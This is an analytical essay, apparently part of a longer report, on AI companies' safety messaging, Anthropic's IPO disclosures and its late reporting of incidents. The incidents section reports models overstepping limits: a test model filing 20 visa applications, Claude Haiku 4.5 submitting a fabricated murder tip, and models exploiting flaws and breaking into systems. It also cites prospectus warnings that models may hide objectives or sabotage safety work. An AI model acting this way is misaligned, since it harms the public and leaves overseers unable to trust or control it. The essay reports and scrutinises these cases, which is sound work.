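Two weeks later, on 29 September, Amodei was a guest at a White House event to celebrate the start of a "Golden Age" and highlight AI. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Palantir were due to attend. OpenAI held DevDay, its annual conference for software developers, in San Francisco the same day. Curi and Fried reported that morning that the company was advertising more than 20 launches and that sources expected them to include a new always-on AI agent. Greg Brockman had volunteered to go to Washington because Altman was giving the DevDay keynote.

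People were understandably confused. Within a month they had heard that AI might kill everyone and that a golden age was beginning, and some of the same executives were involved in both messages. But the White House organized the celebration and chose its theme. It wanted AI leaders on stage as a sign of national success, which made their warnings more awkward for the administration. OpenAI had also acted in keeping with the warnings that week by scrapping the release of an updated Astra because of safety concerns, although it still planned future Astra models.

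### What Altman said about "some bad things"

Altman made the remark in an interview that Politico published on 4 October. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Khanna's summary for Axios is close to Altman's words.

It's closer than some of the headlines. Futurism's headline for Tangermann's article said the world would have to "suffer for the glories of AI". Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026), published by The Next Web, puts different words in quotation marks.

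In the rest of his answer, Altman said the general public should have access to powerful AI because he expected people to do far more good than bad with it, according to *Altman*, Malmén's (2026) report for the Swedish news site Omni. He disagreed with the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory in San Francisco should keep it, prevent anything bad from happening and hand out the benefits. He was contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, but Amodei's three steps would apply to every frontier company, and none of the steps would leave the technology with a single laboratory.

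The "bad things" were the harm that results from letting many people use a tool that some will misuse. Societies accept such harm from cars, and reasonable people disagree about how much is acceptable.

Altman's refusal to accept a loss of control is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's conduct than the sentence Khanna picked out. A month earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had written that no laboratory knew how to align and monitor AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company that rejects any serious risk of losing control needs a way to detect that risk, and Pachocki's essay is largely about how OpenAI's best tool for doing so is failing. Malmén pointed readers to conflicting signs of how Altman would respond. Politico thought Altman had moved some way toward Anthropic's more cautious position, while a source told the Financial Times there was no chance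 that he would slow down.

### Whether the two messages contradict each other

Amodei's best-known estimate contains both messages. He gave it at an Axios event in Washington on 17 September 2025, a year before the September essay. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios's *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025).

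The two numbers are consistent, because they describe the same uncertain future and add up to 100%. A surgeon who says that an operation cures three patients in four and kills the fourth would mislead the patient only by leaving out one of the numbers. Lawmakers complained to Curi that AI leaders promise prosperity and warn of doom in a single appearance, but for an executive who holds this view, doing so is more honest than telling investors about the 75% and Congress about the 25%.

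Other AI leaders have spoken similarly. Musk has put his own figure as high as 20% while saying the outcome will most likely be good. Sundar Pichai of Google has called the underlying risk "pretty high" and said he is optimistic.

The 25% is a rough number, though. Amodei's two figures don't allow for a mixed result, such as cured diseases alongside mass unemployment, which seems at least as plausible as either extreme. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but "really, really badly" could also cover a dictatorship or an economic collapse. His 25% therefore can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%, which covers only the death of all humans within the next ten years.

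The complaint has more force here because Amodei's emphasis has changed over time. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. By May 2026 he was "changing the narrative", according to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. In September he again listed serious economic disruption among the dangers. People who each heard only one of these messages would have quite different ideas of what he expects.

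Amodei had noticed the same problem in others. In January 2026 he called it "unfortunate" that public debate had swung from exaggerated doom in 2023 and 2024 to an equally one-sided focus on opportunity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His own writing may have added to the impression. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explained that he had used one long essay to describe the hopes for AI and was now using another to map the risks. The two essays make sense together, but few people in a congressional office will read both.

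### Why the companies keep building what they warn about

Even for someone who believes both numbers, whether anyone should build the technology depends on how good and how bad the outcomes would be. Suppose a good outcome is better than never building advanced AI by *B*, and a bad outcome is worse by *L*. With Amodei's odds, building is worth 0.75*B* − 0.25*L* on average, which is positive only if *L* is less than three times *B*. Most people would probably say that human extinction is more than three times as bad as abundance is good, and if the only choice were whether to build, they ought to refuse.

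The companies answer that they don't face that choice, because others will build AI whatever they do. Amodei wrote that staying out would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. Anthropic tries to avoid both by competing on safety so that rivals have to follow, which he calls a "race to the top". Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had pursued ever larger computers because its leaders saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence how AI turns out. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's dangerous AI.

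This argument depends on how much one company changes the risk. If the chance of disaster were 25% with Anthropic in the field and 30% without it, Anthropic would be making the world safer, even while building something with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. But if its presence pushes everyone to go faster, the chance without it might be only 20%, and Anthropic would be making the world more dangerous. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Coxon's accusation amounts to the second case, because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing each other to go faster.

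Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes it can't remain at the frontier any other way. But he stressed that he didn't necessarily think greatly accelerating research was the right thing for the field to do collectively. In an arms race like this, each competitor may want all of them to slow down and still prefer racing to being the only one that does. A company in that position can, without contradiction, ask governments to limit everybody and keep building until they act.

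That defense depends on what the companies do when restraint goes against their interests. OpenAI made sacrifices when it paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident and when it gave up the updated Astra. Anthropic's immediate commitment in September was to let evaluators in, which makes later promises easier to check but doesn't slow development by itself. Most of the slowing in Amodei's plan comes from steps that need other companies and governments, so his "must" committed Anthropic to less than it seemed to.

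OpenAI's public statements were also inconsistent. In April, Lehane had complained about extreme predictions that hadn't come true. In September, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Lehane told Curi and Fried that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to "revisit past assumptions". This explanation is plausible, since much had changed over the summer, but a congressional aide who had listened to Lehane in the spring could reasonably ask which of the company's statements to believe.

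Alex Bores offered a more damaging explanation, writing on X in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI said on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory safety requirements at the national level. A company that would fall too far behind if it slowed down alone has good reason to want rules that bind its rivals too, so working against such rules would do far more than a product launch to undermine its case for continuing to build.

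## Senator Moreno's letter to Dario Amodei

In his letter of 5 October, Senator Bernie Moreno said he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to put "their hard-earned savings" into Anthropic while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction", according to *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026).

Moreno drew his evidence from Anthropic's own people, citing Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's 25% figure. He added that Amodei had told CNN he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him".

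Moreno also wrote that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That implies revenue of roughly $48 billion a year. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, which is consistent with that figure. Investors pay 42 times revenue only if they expect a company to become vastly bigger, which for Anthropic means expecting AI to take over a large part of the economy's work. Amodei's warnings start from the same expectation, so they conflict with the valuation less than Moreno supposed.

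Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how superintelligence could improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and defend against AI attacks. According to 李's summary, Moreno argued that addressing the risks of frontier AI doesn't require pausing development or giving up the American lead over China. Amodei's September essay had ruled out both, so they disagreed about whether to slow down at all.

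### What a company selling shares has to disclose

Moreno wrote as if Anthropic could choose between inviting people to invest and warning them. But a company that sells shares to the public has to give the warning too, as Ortutay (2026) explained in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

The prospectus must describe the material factors that make the shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrite the sale if the company's filing misstates a material fact or omits a required one. A company whose head of alignment science publicly puts the chance of human extinction above 10% would have trouble arguing that the subject is immaterial.

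The law doesn't require a chief executive to repeat the warning on television, though, and Moreno mainly objected to Amodei's public commentary. But securities law also restricts publicity before an IPO, because promotion can count as an illegal early offer of shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, it gave no price and said the notice was not an offer. A campaign in early October promoting Anthropic's technology could have caused more legal trouble than another warning.

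Investors had also heard about the draft's warnings by the time Moreno wrote. AFP's *Anthropic warns of 'existential' AI risks in IPO filing* (2026) had appeared six days earlier, on 29 September. The early version that Reuters saw devoted 80 pages to risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026).

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October, two days after Curi's article. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, by Ortutay's count, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600.

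According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It said that Claude models write a large and increasing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it or plant flaws in the training of its successors. It added that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

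Mills found that Anthropic had made an admission to investors that is more awkward for the company. It said that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures. Shareholders who want growth will push for more capable models, though capabilities are already ahead of safety measures.

In its draft IPO prospectus, Anthropic described government action as a separate danger, saying that the government's attitude could hurt relationships with customers and partners, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies, especially government contractors, often include such warnings.

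Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

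*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus also lists the risk of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's position on AI safety. Moreno's letter was a mild example of that risk.

### Whether silence would have served investors

Moreno was right that Anthropic wanted money from ordinary savers. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. At the final price, those shares were worth up to about $16 billion.

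The risk of extinction doesn't give those savers a financial reason to choose another investment over Anthropic shares. Suppose the chance of extinction is *q*, and that if humanity survives, the shares will be worth *V* and the other investment *W*. On average, the shares are then worth (1 − *q*)*V* and the other investment (1 − *q*)*W*. The factor (1 − *q*) is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which is the better purchase. One saver's refusal to buy the shares would also make almost no difference to whether extinction happens.

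The disasters that people would survive matter more to an investor. After a serious cyberattack by a Claude model, lawsuits or a government shutdown of the company could make Anthropic's shares worthless while a house or a government bond kept its value. Buyers need to know about that risk before they pay, and they can't do much about it afterwards. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust can choose a majority of the board.

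Moreno was speaking for people who were about to buy shares, who would have borne the cost of anything Anthropic hid. Silence would have benefited existing shareholders who wanted to sell at a high price before anything went wrong, and it might also have spared the company some political attacks.

The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the company was briefly worth more than the $2 trillion Moreno had mentioned, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so $2 trillion was by then a lower multiple of revenue, about 30.

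A saver could still object on moral grounds to funding something that might kill people. This is the strongest form of Moreno's question, and disclosure cannot resolve it. Money paid for newly issued shares in an IPO goes to the company, so the buyers were financing what he called "continued development".

### Rival accounts of the motive

Moreno attributed the warnings to Amodei's "instinct", but other critics have suspected that they are calculated. Some accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled this accusation in June, after the company had suggested, within days of its confidential filing, that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The State of AI, a small news site, argued that talk of existential risk had long required little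 sacrifice from Anthropic and had helped distinguish it from competitors.

In Anthropic's video for prospective investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", and then spoke of managing the risks carefully. If doom impressed investors, Anthropic should have led its sales material with it instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", the reverse of Moreno's complaint.

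The marketing explanation fits recruitment better. Semafor reported in *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire.

David Sacks made a different accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to Briefs Finance's *Anthropic CEO Fires Back* (2025). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. On this account, frightening people leads to safety rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. A hypothetical $20 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

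This could happen, but one law that Anthropic supported is poorly suited to bringing it about. California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish their safety protocols only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, so it exempts start-ups and binds Anthropic and its biggest rivals. Amodei's support in August for a regulator like FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees, fits Sacks's theory better. The largest AI companies could easily become influential in a similar body.

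In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Anthropic's accounts don't fit this well. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It had also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, some of it payable regardless of demand, so it needs its sales to keep growing.

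The best evidence of Amodei's sincerity is that he gave similar warnings long before he had shares to sell to the public. In July 2023 he told a Senate panel that AI could soon help people make biological weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). In the summer of 2026 he and several co-founders signed an open letter asking for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Senior people at OpenAI also signed it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and they had no reason to help market a competitor.

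There is less evidence that the warnings cost Anthropic money. The company clearly lost government business by refusing to give the Pentagon what it wanted, but that decision was about how customers could use Claude. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which kept a key product off the market while the company was preparing to sell shares. That dispute was about whether users could get around the model's safeguards. Hostility to Amodei's warnings may have made officials less forgiving in both cases, though nobody has shown that it did. The warnings seem to have done Anthropic little harm with investors.

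According to Common Dreams, Anthropic employee Samuel Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but keep working on it because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. This mix of motives fits the evidence better than salesmanship or conscience alone, and Amodei can both believe his warnings and benefit from some of them.

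### Anthropic's answer and Warren's questions

Anthropic's founders addressed the substance of Moreno's question in their letter to prospective shareholders. They wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Ortutay observed that Anthropic presents the IPO itself as a step toward reducing AI's risks. On this view, a saver who fears AI has a reason to buy the shares, because the money goes to a more careful developer.

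That works only if Anthropic's presence makes the race safer, which nobody has measured. A worried saver also has some reason to hesitate, because the money would fund faster AI development as well as safety work. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement.

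Anthropic gave no sign that it would take Moreno's advice about tone. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's report that the company was telling investors it might remain a target of the Trump administration and had no plans to change its behavior.

The day after the prospectus came out, another senator, Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Amodei about it. Warren, who had written to the administration in the same week as Moreno's letter, wanted to hear more about the dangers, including whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how raising money from the public would affect the risks, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*. She also asked how much of the company's revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it, and wanted the answers by 3 November, before the shares went on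 sale.

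## Anthropic's disclosure of incidents on government websites

The official's charge that Anthropic was "hiding the ball" depends largely on dates, so it is easier to check than most of the complaints in Curi's article. Anthropic found at least one of the incidents on 28 September. Amodei went to the White House the next day, and the earliest known notice to an affected authority came on 7 October.

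### What the models did

In the two best-documented cases, Claude models filled in and submitted forms on public websites. One of Anthropic's test models sent the State Department 20 applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). A department official told them that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised or hacked any of its systems.

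In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site filtered the tip out as spam before any detective saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

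Anthropic explained the tip in its report, *Investigating unintended model actions*, which ABC News quotes. Haiku was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The instructions were partly to blame, although most people would know not to invent evidence in a murder case without being told. If the model that filled in the visa forms had the same instructions, it almost certainly did not follow the one about personal data, because visa applications ask mostly for personal data.

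Anthropic sorted the incidents into four categories. These include submitting forms, exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, and getting around restrictions on public data, according to IANS. Some incidents involved federal, state and local government websites, which Anthropic did not name because some of the affected parties had asked it not to. The company judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the behavior occurred while Anthropic was using Claude internally, outside any test. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

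The State Department official's assurance covers only one agency. Because the agencies are unnamed, the public can't tell whether Claude ran commands through a software flaw on a government site, which would be much closer to a break-in than filling in a form.

The press described the incidents more harshly than Anthropic did. Axios put "breaches" in its headline. The New York Times wrote that the agents "tried to gain access to a range of government websites", as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). "Breach" is the wrong word for the visa applications and the tip, which went through forms open to anyone. The SI Force used "fraudulent", which is closer because the information was false, though a test model had nothing to gain from a visa.

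### When Anthropic told each authority

| Date (2026) | Event | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| May | A test model submits one visa application | State Department official |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false murder tip | Philadelphia police |
| August | The test model submits 19 more visa applications | State Department official |
| Monday 28 September | Anthropic discovers the false tip | Anthropic, as the police relayed it |
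| Tuesday 29 September | Amodei signs the accord at the White House | Public event |
| Sunday 4 October | Trump announces the SI Force | Public announcement |
| Wednesday 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police | Philadelphia police |
| Thursday 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department | State Department official |
| Friday 9 October | Anthropic contacts the SI Force | SI Force leaders |
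| Friday 9 October, by 6:47 p.m. | Anthropic publishes its report | Time stamp on Axios's first story |

Sources differ on when the White House found out. Curi wrote that Anthropic told US officials on Thursday 8 October, which matches the State Department's account. But in a statement Axios published on Friday evening, the leaders of the SI Force wrote that Anthropic had contacted them "earlier today". They probably heard on Friday, though they may have drafted the statement on Thursday and released it a day later.

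In that case the task force responsible for AI companies had at most a day's notice of the report, while a city police department had two. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October and told them it would publish that Friday. Anthropic may have spoken to someone else at the White House before it contacted the SI Force, because it wrote in its report that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

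Anthropic told the police that it found the false tip on 28 September. The SI Force's leaders wrote only that the company discovered the incidents "in late September", and nobody has given an exact date for the discovery of the visa applications. So when Amodei met Trump on 29 September, somebody at Anthropic knew that Claude had sent a false tip to a city police department, but the company may not yet have known that a model had applied to the federal government for visas.

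The police had a different complaint from the White House, calling "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Eighty-one days passed between the tip and Anthropic's call, and the company noticed nothing for the first 72. It didn't notice the May visa application for about four months or longer. These delays mainly show poor monitoring. Only the last nine to eleven days, between the discovery and the various notices, bear on whether Anthropic hid something it knew.

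Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) suggests that both delays angered the police. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip.

### What Amodei signed on 29 September

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

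The companies also agreed to protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

The accord probably didn't require Anthropic to tell the government about incidents, since Basu mentions no such duty. The outside auditors report to a committee of each company's board, so an incident could go through the whole process without anyone in government hearing of it.

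The SI Force's response also suggests that the accord has no clause about reporting. In a statement on 9 October, the force's leaders wrote that Trump had "secured a memorandum of understanding with America's frontier SI labs", which seems to be another name for the accord. They told Anthropic and the other companies to "honor their obligations" but did not quote a clause about reporting. They had good reason to quote one if it existed, since it would have clearly shown that Anthropic was in the wrong.

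Amodei's silence is still hard to defend as good faith. He was promising the president better control over what Anthropic's models did to other people's systems, a day after the company had found that this control had failed again. He could have said, before the investigation was finished, that Anthropic had found another problem and would report back.

The news wouldn't have shocked officials, who already knew that models were misbehaving on the internet. Three days earlier, Axios had published a story about thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Basu described the accord as Washington's response to those failures. But officials apparently didn't know that some of this misbehavior had happened on government websites.

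The timing also embarrassed the administration. Trump had praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" at the event, and ten days later his officials were explaining why one of those companies had taken more than a week to tell them about visa applications from an AI. Those officials might well feel deceived, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

### The order to report incidents

The SI Force's leaders responded to Anthropic's disclosure with new demands on the whole industry. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, calling it "a critical national security obligation". They told Anthropic to be open immediately with the public and everyone involved, and to provide "remediation services" to affected organizations and any Americans it had harmed. They added that every AI company must report incidents immediately, cooperate with federal and state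 law enforcement, repair any damage and add safeguards to prevent a repeat.

Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders didn't explain how they would enforce the directive or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. The statement also cites no law, sets no deadline more precise than "immediately" and doesn't define an incident. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

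So the order was "not optional" mainly in the sense that ignoring it would anger the administration. That can be a serious threat even without a stated penalty, because the government buys AI, controls exports and can investigate companies through the Federal Trade Commission, which one of the SI Force's leaders runs. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to take the threat seriously, since it had already lost Pentagon business and had one of its models put under export controls that year.

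The missing definition of an incident matters more in practice than the missing penalty. Twenty visa applications could count as twenty incidents, as two (one in May and a batch in August), or as a single fault in one model's instructions. If companies have thousands of incidents to report, and every one is due immediately, officials will receive more reports than they can read and may miss an important one. But a narrower rule might have excluded a murder tip that went straight to a spam folder.

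The word "immediately" also rules out what Anthropic had just done, which was to investigate first and report afterwards. But the SI Force didn't exist when Anthropic found the false tip, and it was five days old when its leaders declared reporting compulsory.

The task force was also not ready to receive reports. It held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, six days after issuing the order, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The charter gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the task force's four leaders, was to build the system through which companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The members commissioned a report on AI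 risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules.

This supports the companies' complaint to Curi that the administration's process wasn't straightforward. In mid-October, AI companies had a duty to report, according to the administration, but there was no settled form, threshold or deadline for doing so. These gaps don't excuse the delay in telling the State Department or the police, since Anthropic didn't need a federal reporting system to contact the organizations whose websites its models had used.

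### Whether Anthropic was hiding the ball

Anthropic's account met with suspicion partly because of events that summer. On 30 July the company revealed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. In an August letter, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had found every such action and what internal rules determined when it told the government (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Casar wrote again on 2 September to complain that the company had not fully answered either question (Casar, 2026). A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that its first review had missed.

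The charge that Anthropic hid the incidents is true only if Anthropic and Amodei both knew about them by 29 September and somebody decided to keep quiet. Anthropic knew about the false tip by then, but it is uncertain whether it knew about the visa applications. Amodei probably knew too, because a chief executive about to sign a safety accord with the president would normally be briefed on new safety problems, though one day is a short time for news of a spam-filtered form to reach the head of a large company. There is no public evidence that anyone decided to keep quiet.

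Anthropic replied that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. There are decent reasons to finish a review first. When someone finds a strange form submission in a log, the company doesn't yet know how many more there are, which models were responsible, whether the behavior is continuing or whom to notify. Officials would also object if the company reported its first guess to the White House and then had to correct it repeatedly within days.

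The order also matches Anthropic's earlier practice. The company began reviewing its security tests on 23 July and published a week later, after going through about 141,000 transcripts. It found the batch containing the fourth break-in in August and disclosed the case on 9 September, according to SecurityWeek. No White House meeting was pending in either case, so the October delay was more likely the company's usual practice than a decision to protect one event.

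But routinely finishing the review before giving any warning can be a mistake. Other fields separate the first warning from the full report. European data-protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data and lets it supply the details later. Anthropic was not under that rule in this case, but the same reasoning applies, because the State Department could have searched its own records for other strange applications while Anthropic was still searching its logs. An early warning would have done Anthropic little harm except for some embarrassment on 29 September.

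The reply also fits badly with the order of the notices. By Wednesday 7 October, Anthropic knew enough to tell the Philadelphia police and, it seems, to promise them a report for Friday, so its reviews must have been nearly complete. If the SI Force heard only on Friday, as its leaders wrote, unfinished reviews don't explain the last two days of delay. Anthropic may have wanted to tell the affected agencies before the White House, which is defensible, or to give Washington little time to respond before publication.

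Anthropic reported the incident to people who had no idea it had happened, which is evidence against a cover-up. The Philadelphia police had the tip in a spam folder and learned about it from Anthropic. The State Department had processed none of the applications, and its official described learning of them from the company. If Anthropic had wanted to hide these two cases, its best option was to say nothing, and that might well have worked. This does not rebut the narrower accusation that Anthropic held the news back until the celebrations were over.

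Anthropic's internal records could settle the matter. Its logs would show the day on which a reviewer first flagged the visa applications. If that was after 29 September, Amodei could not have disclosed them at the meeting, and the complaint would be reduced to one false tip in Philadelphia. The notes and messages from his preparation for the trip would show whether he knew about the tip. The most telling evidence would be a message in which an employee proposed warning the government early and a manager said to wait, because the manager's reason would either confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation. A written rule from before September that reviews must come first would help the company considerably. Casar had asked for such rules in August.

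Based on what is public, Anthropic was slow, and Amodei may have left out something that those present would have wanted to hear. That justifies the official's annoyance, but not Kommersant's reporting of concealment as fact.

### Friday nights and weekends

Curi wrote that "Friday night news dumps and consequential weekend blog posts" had become the two companies' "bread and butter", and treated the report of 9 October as an example. The dates of the companies' main safety disclosures and essays that summer and autumn support only half of this claim.

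| Date (2026) | Day | Published by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Tuesday | OpenAI | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Thursday | Anthropic | Three break-ins during security tests |
| 26 August | Wednesday | OpenAI | Full technical report on its incident |
| 31 August | Monday | Anthropic | Plans to improve alignment and security |
| 6 September | Sunday | OpenAI | Two posts on AI that helps build AI |
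| 9 September | Wednesday | Anthropic | Follow-up report, with a fourth break-in |
| 12 September | Saturday | Amodei | Essay calling for a slower pace |
| 9 October | Friday evening | Anthropic | Incidents on government and other websites |

OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive published their warnings on consecutive weekends, and Congress and the White House spent the following days reacting. The two companies made another weekend announcement after Curi's article, jointly disclosing weaknesses in internet cryptography on Saturday 5 December.

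The Friday-night dumps are harder to find, since five of the six publications about incidents, including the most damaging ones, came out between Monday and Thursday. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* confirms that the July disclosure came on a Thursday, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is dated a Monday. OpenAI also announced three more incidents within days of its first disclosure, as CBS News reported, and another in early August, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. The exact days of those two announcements could change the count a little. Axios's story about thousands of incidents appeared on Saturday 26 September, and if the companies released the information the evening before, Curi would have a second example.

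The one clear case, 9 October, looks bad. Publishing an awkward report on a Friday evening invites the suspicion that Anthropic hoped fewer people would read it, and the company had known since at least Wednesday that it would publish on Friday. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic wanted to tell the affected agencies first and publish as soon as it had done so. Waiting until Monday would have delayed the report by another weekend, and officials were already going to complain about delay.

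If the aim was to avoid attention, it failed before the report was out. The Philadelphia police had gone public by 3:08 that afternoon, when CBS News posted its update. Axios had the SI Force's full statement by 6:47 p.m., when Curi and colleagues published their first version, and The New York Times covered the story the same day.

The essays probably came out on a weekend because Amodei and Pachocki gave little thought to Washington's working week. They can't have been trying to hide anything, since Amodei gave a television interview the morning after his essay and OpenAI didn't have to publish Pachocki's warning at all. The reason makes little difference to a congressional aide who comes in on Monday to find that an AI company has announced a danger to the world and that the senator wants a position on it by lunchtime.

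## Anthropic's draft AI safety bill

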